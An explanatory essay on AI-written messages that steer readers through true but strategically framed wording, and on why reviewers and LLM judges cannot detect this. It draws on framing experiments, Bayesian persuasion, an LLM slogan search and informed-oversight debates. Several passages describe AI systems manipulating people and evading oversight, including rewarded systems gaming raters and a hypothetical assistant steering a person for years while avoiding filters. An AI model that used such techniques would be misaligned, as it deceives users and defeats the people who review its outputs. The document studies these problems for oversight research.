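# Messages engineered for effects on their readers that reviewers cannot see

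## What a reviewer of a message is asked to judge

AI systems now write a great deal of advice, explanation and argument that affects the people who read it. Developers check that influence mostly by having a person or another language model rate messages for accuracy, helpfulness or safety. These ratings assess the text, and only indirectly assess what a particular reader goes on to believe or do, or why the system produced those words rather than others. Whether a message can steer its reader and still look neutral to a reviewer is a question for research on both AI manipulation and AI oversight.

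Take a hospital that uses an AI system to write short notes to patients. One patient has a condition that doctors treat with either an operation or tablets. The figures, invented for this example, are simple. Of every 100 people who have the operation, 90 survive, and nearly all the survivors recover fully. Of every 100 people who take the tablets, 70 stay well for five years and 30 relapse. Here is one note the system could send:

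> Of every 100 people who have the operation, 90 come through it, and nearly all of them recover fully. Of every 100 who take the tablets, 30 relapse within five years. Both are reasonable choices, and we will support you in either.

And here is another:

> Of every 100 people who take the tablets, 70 are still well after five years. Of every 100 who have the operation, 10 die and nearly all the others recover fully. Both are reasonable choices, and we will support you in either.

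Suppose this patient would choose the operation after reading the first note and the tablets after reading the second. Experiments on framing give some reason to think real patients can behave this way. A reviewer, who rates a message without being its recipient, would pass either note, because each gives correct figures, covers both treatments in a kind tone, and recommends neither.

A sharper reviewer might ask for the survival and death figures together. That would only partly help because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out, one of them still has to come first. Even if every wording influences readers in some direction, people can still object to the choice of a particular one. The encyclopedia gives the example of a crowded subway car, where Jones cannot avoid bumping into people but is not excused for deliberately bumping a rival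 for a job out of the door just as it closes.

### Content, effect and intended effect

A reviewer could rate the note on its content, judging whether the figures are correct, whether anything important is missing, and whether the tone is decent. The reviewer could instead rate its effect, which is what the patient comes to believe or do. A third option is to rate its intended effect, which is a change in the patient that explains why the system produced this wording rather than another.

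A message's intended effect and its actual effect can easily differ. The hospital's statisticians might report survival figures for operations and relapse figures for drugs out of habit, and the system might copy them. The patient then leans towards surgery, although neither the statisticians nor the system intended this. Or the system might choose exactly the same text to get more people into surgery, but send it to someone who has already settled on tablets. In that case, the message doesn't have its intended effect.

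In lectures published in 1962, the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished between what a speaker says, what the speaker does in saying it (informing, warning, promising), and what the speaker brings about by saying it (convincing or frightening someone). He called the last of these the perlocutionary act, and it can happen whether or not the speaker meant it to. A reviewer of a note to a patient can usually tell from the words that it informs rather than commands, but whether it frightens the patient away from an operation depends on the patient.

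The patient may also fail to notice the steering, but evidence that recipients miss something doesn't show that reviewers would miss it too. The patient has one note and a decision to make, while the reviewer has no stake in the decision and perhaps a few hundred other notes for comparison.

### Persuasion, manipulation and framing

In AI research, persuasion commonly means any attempt, honest or not, to change beliefs or behaviour through communication. Jones and Bergen (2024) use the word in roughly this way in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, a review of work on persuasive language models, and divide persuasion into two kinds. Rational persuasion works openly, through reasons, evidence and sound argument, while manipulation works covertly, by exploiting weaknesses in how someone decides. Deception is manipulation that works through false beliefs. Framing, by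 contrast, is a technique of presenting the same facts with different wording, order or emphasis, which can change the response. The two patient notes differ only in framing. It is less clear whether either is manipulative, and Jones and Bergen concede that there may be no sharp line between rational persuasion and manipulation when someone uses facts selectively.

Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts the candidates into influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure short of coercion, and finds counterexamples to each. If bypassing reason means leaving it out altogether, as in popular stories about subliminal advertising, hardly any everyday manipulation qualifies, but if any non-rational influence counts, so does dressing well for an interview. Trickery fits Iago but not nagging. A workable definition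 is persuasion that gets around the recipient's reasoning, often but not always covertly, since a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation by four features instead of a single definition: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They acknowledge problems with each.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. If the hospital rewarded its AI for every operation booked, the AI would have an incentive to write the first note. Researchers diagram this as a path from the system's action, through the patient's state of mind, to the system's reward. But a system may never act on an incentive, because its training was too short or its abilities too limited. An untrained system could also produce a manipulative message by chance,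 though the probability is tiny.

Intent is meant to separate accidental effects from systematic ones. Carroll and colleagues attribute it to a system when one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour bears on some objective. Nobody agrees on how to measure that, but without intent as a criterion, a system that is only trying things at random while it learns would count as a manipulator.

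Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. On one view, manipulation probably requires covertness, because a person who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, while one who knows and does not accept it faces coercion. It is hard to say what the person must be unaware of. It might be the system's decision procedure, its training, or the fact that a system is involved at all. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation but warns against tying the two too closely.

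To judge whether a message harmed someone, a reviewer has to compare how the person fared with how they would have fared without it, and people change for many reasons that don't involve AI. Some influence looks beneficial. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, largely through inertia, and many people approve of the result.

None of these features is in the patient note itself. The incentive is in the reward scheme, and the intent is in the process that produced the wording. Whether the influence is covert depends on what the patient understands, and whether it is harmful depends on a comparison with a treatment the patient did not have.

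### Intention without a mind

Intent is treated with the most suspicion of the four. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) observes that most people take AI systems to lack intentions, so a definition of manipulation based on the manipulator's intentions is hard to apply when the manipulator is an AI system. More recent work often refers to objectives instead. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), for example, defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. This leaves part of the problem unsolved, because someone still has to say what makes an outcome the system's objective.

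A reviewer can judge whether a system intended an effect without a theory of machine minds, by asking whether the system would still have produced this wording if the wording had lacked the effect. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal version of this test. An agent intended an outcome of its action if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as a side effect. Bob would have no reason to light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, but he would still want to light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore intended to collect the money but not to destroy the car.

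In the hospital example, the system sent the first note and the patient chose surgery. Suppose the patient would also have chosen surgery after the second note. If the second note would then have served the system's objective equally well, surgery was an intended effect of the first note. If the system would still have favoured the first note, for example because its training rewarded a close match to the hospital's template, surgery was a side effect.

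The simple test can fail when a system has more than one reason for its choice. Suppose the system favours the first note both because it is easier to read and because it fills operating theatres. Guaranteeing the surgery would not make the second note as good, since it would still be harder to read, so the test would wrongly clear the system. Ward and colleagues instead guarantee several outcomes at once and look for the smallest set that makes the alternative equally good. Anything in that set counts as intended. They also give a purely behavioural version, in which an observer infers intent from how the system adapts when circumstances change. This matches the version based on the agent's own beliefs only if the agent is robustly optimal, which is a strong assumption for a language model. It also requires comparing messages written under different circumstances, which a reviewer with a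 single note cannot do.

The same question applies, a little more loosely, to processes that involve no planning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out variations of a platform's interface and keeps those that increase some target behaviour, such as purchases. If a variation would not have survived without increasing purchases, that effect explains the design, even though no part of the algorithm contains anything like a plan. Training can select wording in much the same way.

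Jones and Bergen list three ways a language model might come to produce apparently persuasive or deceptive text: by imitating examples in its training data, by being rewarded for such text during training, or by following someone's instructions. A model told to promote surgery and one that learned to do so might send identical notes, but an auditor can read an instruction in a prompt and cannot read a learned tendency off the model's weights in the same way. An experiment in which researchers tell a model to steer its readers shows that the model can do so, but not that ordinary training would produce the habit.

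### Whether accurate argument can manipulate

Some philosophers think a message is not manipulative if every statement in it is true and every argument sound. Dennett (2012), in *Erasmus*, took a position of this kind, which critics summarise as the view that influence is not manipulative so long as it involves the person's rationality. The view is attractive because giving people good reasons is the standard example of treating them with respect, and a definition of manipulation that condemns it seems wrong. Kamphorst and Kalis (2014), in *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation*, reply that many factors other people can adjust always influence rational deliberation and help determine which reasons a person ends up endorsing. The involvement of reason therefore cannot by itself distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence.

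Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, goes further. One of Gorin's cases is very close to the patient note. A doctor does not want to give a 90-year-old woman an expensive treatment that she insists on having. The doctor tells her that 10 percent of patients do not survive it, rather than that 90 percent do, which is equally true, and she declines. That case still exploits a bias, but another involves no bias or bad reasoning. Someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months, and until then gives you sensible advice and sound arguments so that you will trust them. Then they have to leave the country and never tell the lie. Gorin thinks you were still manipulated, even though you had good reasons to believe everything you heard, because the manipulator cared only about whether the reasons would work.

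*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) takes a position between these. It argues that a persuader who sincerely believes a conclusion can still manipulate by deliberately withholding a true fact that the listener might take as evidence against it, provided the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission. Emphasizing some evidence, or framing the case around the strongest points, is not rational manipulation in Breakey's sense, though it may be wrong on other grounds. Neither patient note is rational manipulation by this definition, since each contains or directly implies every figure in the other.

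Much of the disagreement is over whether to look at what happens in the recipient's reasoning, as Dennett does, or at how the influencer picks the reasons, as Gorin does. Gorin's example of the lie that never arrives rests on an intuition that not everyone will share. The example of the doctor is harder to dismiss, because the patient would have decided differently on the same facts. If Gorin is right about the doctor, a reviewer cannot rule out manipulation by verifying every sentence.

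### How ratings enter training and testing

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, developers fit a reward function to those ratings, and training adjusts the model to score well on that function. Carroll and colleagues point out that this gives the model an incentive to win approval by any available means. They suggest that the authoritative tone language models often take, even when wrong, may have fooled the raters. The raters were partly in the recipient's position, since the text was affecting them as they judged it.

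In testing, the reviewer is often an LLM judge, a language model that rates another model's text. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit for deception built at Microsoft. One language model plays the user and holds a six-turn conversation with the system under test. A judge then checks the conversation against ten written criteria, sets aside any that the conversation gave no occasion to test, and marks the rest as met or not. A conversation passes only if it meets every remaining criterion, and the reported rate is the share of conversations that pass. Companies use rates like this to compare systems and decide on releases.

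The judges often disagree with one another. On the same 120 conversations with GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 passed 80% and Grok 4.3 passed 95%. GPT-5.5, judging its own conversations, passed 82%, but it often failed different conversations from Opus. At least one of the two failed 36 conversations, and both failed only 10 of those. These disagreements were about misrepresentation, which a judge can at least look for by comparing a claim with its basis. The patient notes misrepresent nothing, so a perfect judge with this rubric should pass both. The audit also had no human recipients, so it could not measure a message's effect on them.

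When a rating is used only to describe a model, a gap between the rating and the effect makes the description wrong. Training on the rating can widen the gap. Suppose the hospital's system gains reward for every operation booked and loses reward whenever a reviewer flags a note as pushy. "You would be foolish to refuse surgery" might lead to bookings, but it also incurs a penalty. The first patient note leads to bookings without a penalty. If the system produces wording like that during training, the reward will reinforce it, even if nobody at the hospital asked for it.

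## How true, neutral-looking wording can move a reader: theory of persuasion

The two patient notes in the hospital example differ only in which true figures they state and which they leave the patient to work out. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known evidence that people respond to such differences, which comes from questionnaires given to students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia.

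One group of 152 students had to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and choose between two programs. Program A would save 200 people. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose A. Another 155 students read the same story, but with the programs described by how many people would die. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% chose C, although it is the same program as A.

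Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch with prospect theory, their account of how people make risky choices. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which the wording sets. Each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before, so the difference between winning $10 and $20 feels bigger than the difference between winning $110 and $120. When the outcomes are described as lives saved, saving 200 people for certain feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600, so people take the sure thing. When they are described as deaths, losing 400 for certain feels worse than a two-thirds chance of losing 600, so people gamble.

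Neither answer to the disease problem is a mistake in itself, since the expected number of deaths is the same for both programs, but another of their problems does have a wrong answer. They asked 150 people to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) took the sure gain and gambled on the loss. Together those choices amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair, which only 3% chose, gives a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses. When 86 other people saw the two packages already added up, all of them chose the better one. Splitting the decision into two accurately described parts therefore led most people to an option that nobody chose when the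 parts were combined. A modified version with real payoffs produced a similar pattern.

The participants were mostly students answering brief questionnaires, though Tversky and Kahneman also found the reversal on the disease problem among university faculty and physicians. The comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show which people would have answered differently had the wording changed. Tversky and Kahneman also think the frame a person adopts depends partly on the person's norms, habits and character, so the same sentence may not work on everyone.

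The hospital notes have a closer precedent in medicine. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and their colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation. Some were given the outcomes as probabilities of living, others as probabilities of dying. In all three populations, surgery was substantially more attractive when the outcomes were given as probabilities of living. The wording affected even the physicians, who presumably knew that a 90% chance of surviving is a 10% chance of dying.

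McNeil and colleagues also found that people chose surgery more often when the description named the treatments, and when it gave life expectancy instead of cumulative probabilities. Anyone writing an accurate note about lung cancer has to decide all of these points, and each decision affects which treatment the reader chooses.

### What readers may infer from a choice of words

*Numbers do not add up* (2021), a study of framing in medical decisions, reports that few researchers have thoroughly repeated the lung cancer experiment, but that those who did reproduced findings from the original. It also points out that describing lives saved makes people cautious in the disease problem, while describing survival in the lung cancer problem makes them choose surgery, which carries the higher risk of death around the time of treatment. Some researchers have therefore called the lung cancer result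 a reverse framing effect.

This makes framing harder to use, because a writer can't rely on a rule that positive wording makes readers cautious, or that it makes them bold. They have to know how readers respond to this particular choice, from experience or from testing different wordings.

Critics of the classic experiments also object that the two versions of a problem may not mean the same thing to readers. *Numbers do not add up* takes what its title calls a pragmatic approach. Pragmatics is the study of what people understand from an utterance beyond its literal meaning. In the disease problem, the description of Program A mentions the 200 people who will be saved but not the other 400, so a reader could reasonably take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. In the second version, "400 people will die" could likewise mean at least 400. The descriptions of the gambles account for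 all 600 people in both versions. Someone who reads the problem this way has good reason to prefer A in the first version and the gamble, D, in the second.

Doctors, like other people, often lead with the survival figure when they think an operation is a good idea. A patient who hears that figure first may take it as a hint, perhaps correctly. Responding to the frame would then be sensible, because it would carry real information.

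If this objection is right, framing effects are weaker evidence that people are irrational, but they still show that wording changes choices. The objection also strengthens the case against AI systems that choose wording for its effect. A patient who has learned from human doctors that "90 survive" is a mild recommendation will read a note from the hospital's AI system the same way. If the system chose the phrase because it leads more patients to choose surgery, the patient will be misled even though the statement is true.

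### Persuading a judge who makes no mistakes

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, showed that a sender can steer even a reader who handles evidence perfectly, without lying or hiding a result. Their reader is a rational Bayesian, who starts with a probability for each possibility (the prior) and revises it by Bayes's rule when evidence arrives.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, and a judge wants the correct verdict. The judge considers both kinds of mistake equally bad, so convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely (convicting at exactly 50% is an assumption of the model). Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate: whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to run, what to ask an expert witness. The prosecutor must by law report the full outcome, and the judge knows how the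 investigation works.

Suppose 90 of 300 defendants are guilty and the other 210 are innocent. Without an investigation, the judge thinks each one is 30% likely to be guilty and acquits them all. If an investigation always finds the truth, the judge convicts the 90 guilty defendants, or 30% of the total.

A less accurate investigation serves the prosecutor better. Suppose it returns "guilty" for all 90 guilty defendants and for 90 of the 210 innocent ones. Half of the 180 "guilty" reports are then correct, so when the judge sees one, he puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts. He convicts 180 of the 300 defendants, or 60%. The other 120 are certainly innocent and go free.

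The prosecutor can't do better than this. If the investigation returned "guilty" for even one more innocent defendant, the chance of guilt after a "guilty" report would fall below 50%, and the judge would acquit everyone. The judge's belief in guilt still averages 30% across all reports, because it is 50% in six cases out of ten and zero in the other four. Bayes's rule requires this average to match the prior and puts no other limit on the prosecutor. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to win convictions, but each conviction is still a reasonable response to the report.

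An AI system that decides which studies to look up before advising a patient makes a similar choice, but the patient is much less likely than the judge to know how it chooses.

### Adding wording to the evidence

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example, the judge starts from the correct prior that 30% of defendants like the one on trial are guilty. Suppose instead that the prosecutor's opening remarks contain no false statement but leave the judge thinking the figure is 40%.

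The judge now expects 120 of the 300 defendants to be guilty and 180 to be innocent. Given those numbers, a "guilty" report remains convincing as long as the investigation returns "guilty" for no more than 120 of the 180 innocent defendants, or two thirds. So the prosecutor redesigns the investigation to return "guilty" for every guilty defendant and two thirds of the innocent ones. In fact, 90 defendants are guilty and 210 are innocent, so the investigation returns "guilty" for all 90 guilty defendants and 140 innocent ones. The judge convicts all 230, or about 77% of the 300. The true chance of guilt after a "guilty" report is about 39% (90 out of 230), but the judge believes it is 50%.

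| Investigation | Judge's prior | Innocent people convicted | Convictions out of 300 | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 0 | 0 | 210 (70%) |
| Always finds the truth | 30% | 0 | 90 (30%) | 300 (100%) |
| Best for the prosecutor | 30% | 90 | 180 (60%) | 210 (70%) |
| Best for the prosecutor, after framing | 40% | 140 | 230 (77%) | 160 (53%) |

The last column shows how the wording affects the judge's accuracy. Without framing, 70% of verdicts are correct, the same as with no investigation. With framing, only 53% are correct, even though the prosecutor still reports every result honestly. The judge would do better to ignore the report and acquit everyone.

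To do this, the prosecutor needs to know a good deal about the judge. Robertson changes the example to make the judge loss-averse, so that convicting an innocent person hurts more than a correct verdict pleases. If it hurts twice as much, Robertson's payoffs imply that the judge will convict only when at least 75% sure. The highest conviction rate the prosecutor can achieve then falls from 60% to 40%, and an investigation designed for the original judge would produce no convictions. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a different kind of ignorance, in which the judge knows how common guilt is but an inexperienced prosecutor does not. For some classes of problem, it works out which investigations hold up best under that uncertainty.

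### Predicting what a wording will make someone believe

The move from 30% to 40% was an assumption. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Information Design with Large Language Models*, build this step into the theory with a "framing-to-belief mapping", a function that takes a piece of wording and returns the prior that a particular reader would hold after reading it. The sender can choose the wording but can't change the function, which depends on the reader and on social norms.

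In their model, the wording is the same whatever the truth turns out to be. The reader then gets a signal that does depend on the truth, like the report in the prosecutor's case, and updates on it by Bayes's rule. In their running example, a clothing brand picks one slogan for a whole line of clothes, then decides which products to discount. Shoppers learn something about a product from its discount.

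Dütting and colleagues assume that framing works by changing what people believe, rather than how much they care about the outcomes. This assumption fits the pragmatic reading of the disease problem better than it fits prospect theory, in which framing can work without changing anyone's estimate of the deaths. They cite experiments in which people play the same game differently depending on whether it is called the "Community Game" or the "Stock Market Game", apparently because the name changes what they expect of each other. Their model would need extending to cover wording that changes how an outcome feels.

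When the evidence is fixed and the sender can choose only the wording, a small change in belief can have a very large effect or none. With the investigation that returns "guilty" for three sevenths of the innocent, a judge who starts with a 30% belief in guilt convicts 60% of defendants. A judge who starts at 29% puts guilt at just under 49% after a "guilty" report and convicts nobody. Raising the judge's starting belief from 30% to 40% gains the prosecutor nothing, because the judge was already convicting on every "guilty" report. Dütting and colleagues have a similar case in which raising the starting belief from 33% to one third raises the conviction rate from zero to about 66% (the arithmetic works only if one swaps the guilty and the innocent in their description). They prove that jumps like this are typical whenever some signal could occur in every state of the world.

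A sender with a short list of slogans can test each one. Language allows too many wordings for that, so Dütting and colleagues look for the best belief to give the reader, and make the sender's task easier by assuming that some wording exists for every possible belief. Even then, the problem is NP-hard. Unless a large class of problems that seem intractable has fast solutions, no efficient method can get arbitrarily close to the best belief in every case. The problem is hard because a single belief has to work with every signal the reader might receive. A belief that makes a shopper buy after seeing a discount might put them off when there is none, and the combinations multiply as signals and actions are added.

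Choosing the wording and the evidence together is easier, because the sender can adjust one to suit the other. If the judge turns out to start at 29%, the prosecutor can redesign the investigation to return "guilty" for about 41% of the innocent instead of 43%. The conviction rate is then 58.6% instead of falling to zero, so a small error in predicting the reader's belief does the sender little harm. For any given belief, a computer can quickly find the best signals to send by solving a linear program. Searching over the beliefs as well takes longer, but Dütting and colleagues give an approximation method whose running time grows far more slowly than exponentially. They leave open how hard the exact problem is.

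Suppose that the sender cares only about what the reader does, as the prosecutor does, and that wording can produce any belief. The sender's best policy is then to choose wording that makes the desired action look right and to reveal nothing. The judge would believe every defendant guilty and convict all 300. Real readers are protected mainly because wording doesn't change their beliefs that much.

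The hardness result protects them much less, because it concerns the worst cases of large problems, with many possible states and signals. A patient's choice between an operation and tablets is a small problem. A system that writes thousands of notes can try a few dozen phrasings and keep the one that works.

### A search for better slogans

Dütting and colleagues also built a system to carry out such a search. They invented Himalaya, a clothing brand known for durable outdoor gear that wants to sell a new line to mall shoppers who care mostly about looks. They took the facts about the products from a real brand, Patagonia. Shoppers sort the clothes into four categories, based on whether an item is chic or functional and whether it is durable. The researchers set the payoffs so that shoppers gain a little from buying chic clothes and lose heavily on functional ones, while the brand profits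 from every sale. A language model estimated that 65% of the line was functional, and the researchers treated this estimate as the truth.

In this system, one language model writes a slogan of up to 10 words and a product description of up to 100. Another predicts what probabilities a typical target shopper would assign to the four categories after reading them. A third scores the text for soundness, as 0, 0.5 or 1. Conventional software then calculates the best discount policy for those probabilities and how much the brand would earn. The overall score is those earnings multiplied by the soundness score. The writing model receives the overall score, along with the reasoning behind the prediction and the soundness score, and tries again.

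The researchers ran the search twice, first with GPT-5.2 as the writer and then with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.2 predicted the shopper's belief both times. Both runs began with Patagonia's own text, which had the slogan "Build the best product." and described a waterproof jacket for people seeking alpine views or rainbow trout. Claude's best slogan was "City Sharp. Mountain Ready." Its description mentioned clean lines, contemporary cuts and brunch, and left out waterproofing and recycled nylon. GPT-5.2's was "Where style meets substance." Its description kept the technical details but put style first. Both outscored the original, and Claude made bigger changes between rounds and reached the higher score. Neither reached the score that would be possible if wording could induce any belief.

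Dütting and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean Patagonia writes bad advertisements, since its text was probably written for people who like rainbow trout. The result also doesn't show that a language model would steer shoppers unprompted, because the instructions told the writer to sway the target shoppers and added that withholding information can help.

The soundness score was meant to keep the descriptions truthful. Its prompt told the scoring model to look for contradictions of the brand's facts and for invented specifics, such as an award the brand never won. The prompt allowed omissions and subjective claims such as "stylish", and it told the model to "be generous". But omissions and claims about style are what would lead a shopper to believe that functional clothes are chic. A description could therefore get full marks for soundness and still badly mislead readers about most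 of the products.

The soundness score tests the claims in the text but not the belief the text induces. This is a little odd, because the system already had a prediction of what shoppers would believe and an estimate of what was true. Comparing the two would have given a rough measure of how misleading each description was. Instead, the system used the predicted belief to calculate the brand's earnings and guide the writer's next attempt.

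To see whether models can predict human beliefs, Dütting and colleagues recruited 55 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The participants read the original Patagonia text and compared the four categories two at a time, choosing the one more likely to describe the products from the target customer's point of view. The researchers converted these answers into probabilities with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a strength that determines how often it should win a comparison. GPT-5.2's predictions, averaged over ten attempts, were very close to the human result. Claude's were further off but put the categories in the same order. The models' answers varied less than the people's.

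This is decent evidence that a model can predict how people will take one ordinary product description, but much weaker evidence that the search worked, because nobody showed the winning slogans to the participants. The improvement was measured only with GPT-5.2's predictions, and a search that keeps whatever scores well will also tend to keep wordings for which the prediction is wrong in the brand's favour. The participants were also guessing how another kind of person would see the products, which isn't the same as forming a belief of their own, and nobody had to decide whether to buy a jacket. Finding out whether AI-written steering changes what people do requires experiments in which people read it and then choose.

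### True information that leads to a worse choice

The prosecutor and the clothing brand both want something that may be bad for the reader, but a writer with good intentions also has to choose what to include and stress. In *How much can value learning be disentangled*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Stuart Armstrong argues that a helpful AI explaining something to a less intelligent person would simplify, leave out arguably relevant details, and emphasise whatever aids understanding. A clever manipulator would do the same. Requiring the AI to be truthful doesn't separate the two, since the order of the facts can steer a person even when the AI presents the whole truth. The only difference Armstrong can find is whether the person ends up understanding the situation better.

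A commenter on the post gave an example in which even a better understanding isn't enough. A learner repeatedly chooses between two options that pay varying amounts. The learner thinks the first pays 1 on average and the second 2. In fact, the first pays 1/2 on average and the second 2/3. Both estimates are too high but in the right order, so the learner picks the second option and does as well as possible.

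Now someone shows the learner many genuine results from the second option and none from the first. The learner correctly concludes that the second option pays about 2/3. The estimate for the first is still 1, so the learner switches to it and starts earning 1/2 instead of 2/3. If single results vary about as much as the learner's initial uncertainty, just four results averaging 2/3 are enough to cause the switch, because they lower the estimate for the second option to 0.93.

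Every observation was true, and the learner now has a more accurate picture of the world, but the commenter thought that doing this on purpose should count as manipulation. The example relies on a learner who always takes the option that currently looks best. After enough disappointing results from the first option, the learner would lower that estimate too and go back to the second, whereas a patient choosing an operation can't keep trying options in this way.

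Suppose a patient is too hopeful about both the operation and the tablets, but rightly prefers the tablets. The hospital's system sends them a thorough and accurate account of the tablets' side effects. They become more realistic about the tablets, stay too hopeful about the operation, and choose the operation. A reviewer would find no inaccuracies in the account, and tests before and after would show that the patient's knowledge had improved.

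Other commenters were less worried than Armstrong. One pointed out that teachers measure understanding well enough, and that calling a good lesson "manipulation" stretches the word. Armstrong replied that some religious groups do regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so judging whether a change in someone's mind is an improvement involves the judge's own values. A later post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, still treats the problem as unsolved, because people's goals are unsettled and open to influence, and it is hard to say in principle when changing them counts as good advice.

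The same commenter who objected to calling teaching manipulation suggested a more practical rule of choosing facts by their value to the person receiving them. Decision theorists' standard measure for this is the value of information, which is how much better someone can expect to choose after learning something. The writer who gave the two-option example replied that this measure assumes the person's current beliefs are correct. By those beliefs, free information can never be expected to make a decision worse, because the person can always ignore it. If the hospital asked the patient beforehand whether they wanted to hear more about the tablets, the patient would therefore have good reason to say yes. Only someone who knew that the other estimate was also wrong could see the harm.

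## What a reviewer can infer from the text alone: theory of oversight

A reviewer who reads one of the hospital's notes sees the wording but not how the system arrived at it. This is an instance of what Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls the informed oversight problem, which is how to give an evaluator enough of what an AI system knows to judge its output correctly. Christiano is concerned with training. The process that produced an output can contain information about its quality that the output itself lacks, and if the reward doesn't depend on that information, a very bad output can receive a high reward.

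In Christiano's example, someone asks an AI system for an original painting, and the system closely copies a picture the evaluator has never seen. The painting looks fine, so to judge it the evaluator needs to know which other pictures the system drew on. That might be easy if the system looks pictures up in an external memory, since the evaluator can check the record. If the system memorised the picture during training, the evaluator would need new techniques to find it in the weights.

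A smarter evaluator doesn't necessarily do better. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an article on a site that explained mathematics and AI alignment, shows this with a one-way function, which is easy to run forwards but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the system has to output a string that the function produces from some input beginning with 111. The system can pick such an input and run the function, but the evaluator sees only a random-looking string and can't tell whether it came from the right kind of input, even if the evaluator is much smarter than the system. In this version, the system can easily fix the problem by also handing over the input, so that the evaluator can run the function and check that the result matches.

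Now suppose the system must pick a random string that doesn't come from a short input beginning with 111. A commenter on the Arbital article pointed out that a short proof can show that a string is bad but not that it is good, so an honest system has no such proof to offer. Arbital's more everyday example is a system that should draw cat pictures without hidden messages. An evaluator who can't detect the messages has to give every cat picture the same score.

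The patient note resembles this second version. The hospital's system can show that its figures are correct, but nothing in the note could rule out that it chose the wording for its effect on bookings.

### Why explanations don't settle it

Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in online discussions of AI alignment, asked Christiano why the evaluator couldn't give a low rating to anything it didn't understand. Christiano answered that every action has some consequences the evaluator understands and some it doesn't, so there is no class of fully understood actions to permit. The rule would also rule out much of what makes a capable system useful, because some things work for reasons that are very hard to discover. For example, a hospital might find that patients remember notes better in one layout than in another without anyone knowing why.

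Dai also suggested asking the system for an explanation along with each action. Another participant replied by describing an agent that searches for plans that serve a malicious goal, keeps only those with a normal-sounding explanation, and outputs a plan with its explanation. The evaluator then gets an explanation that does support the plan but leaves out why the agent picked it.

One could reward the system for how informative its explanations are, but Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation sometimes lowers the evaluator's opinion of the action. "I led with the survival figure because it persuades more patients to have surgery" is very informative, but a system that wrote it would probably lose more reward from the reviewer's disapproval than it gained for being informative.

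Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* makes a second proposal, which combines rare detection with proportionally larger penalties. In the one-way function example, the evaluator could guess short inputs at random. If it catches one forbidden string in 1,000, a penalty more than 1,000 times the gain from cheating makes cheating a net loss on average. Saunders assumes that the evaluator can describe a set of hints, at least one of which would expose the concealment, and that the system correctly understands the penalties. The first assumption is hard to meet for messages. The evaluator can check a guessed input by seeing whether it reproduces the string, but a reviewer who guesses that the system chose a note to increase bookings can't confirm the guess by rereading the note.

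### Christiano and Dai on filtering messages

The analogy with one-way functions is limited, though, because people can study what a message does to its readers, while nobody can reverse the function. Christiano relied on a similar point in a 2021 exchange with Dai about manipulative messages.

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* imagines a society that handles AI more competently than Christiano expects and still ends badly. In the comments, Dai asked how people in the story avoid AI-written manipulation without cutting themselves off from everyone except trusted sources. Christiano replied that automated systems would look at most messages before people did and report their intended effect.

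Dai then proposed a hard case. An attacker tells an AI assistant to talk to Christiano in the attacker's name, perhaps for years, to maximize the chance that Christiano adopts and spreads some ideology. The assistant also tries to avoid triggering any filters. The case is hard because a filter would have to distinguish this from an ordinary conversation between two people about what is right.

Christiano answered that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. This is clearest when an attacker generates many messages and picks the one it expects to manipulate the target best, because an equally sophisticated defender would predict the same effects from that message. Christiano thought it better to look at those effects directly than to work out whether the sender is malicious.

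Dai had guessed at a filter of the other kind, which models what the sender would naturally say and flags anything unusual, but immediately saw a problem with it. People change their minds, and if someone honestly reached a surprising view, their own AI might warn them that voicing it would make a friend's AI suspicious. What people said to each other about morality would then depend on what the filters would flag.

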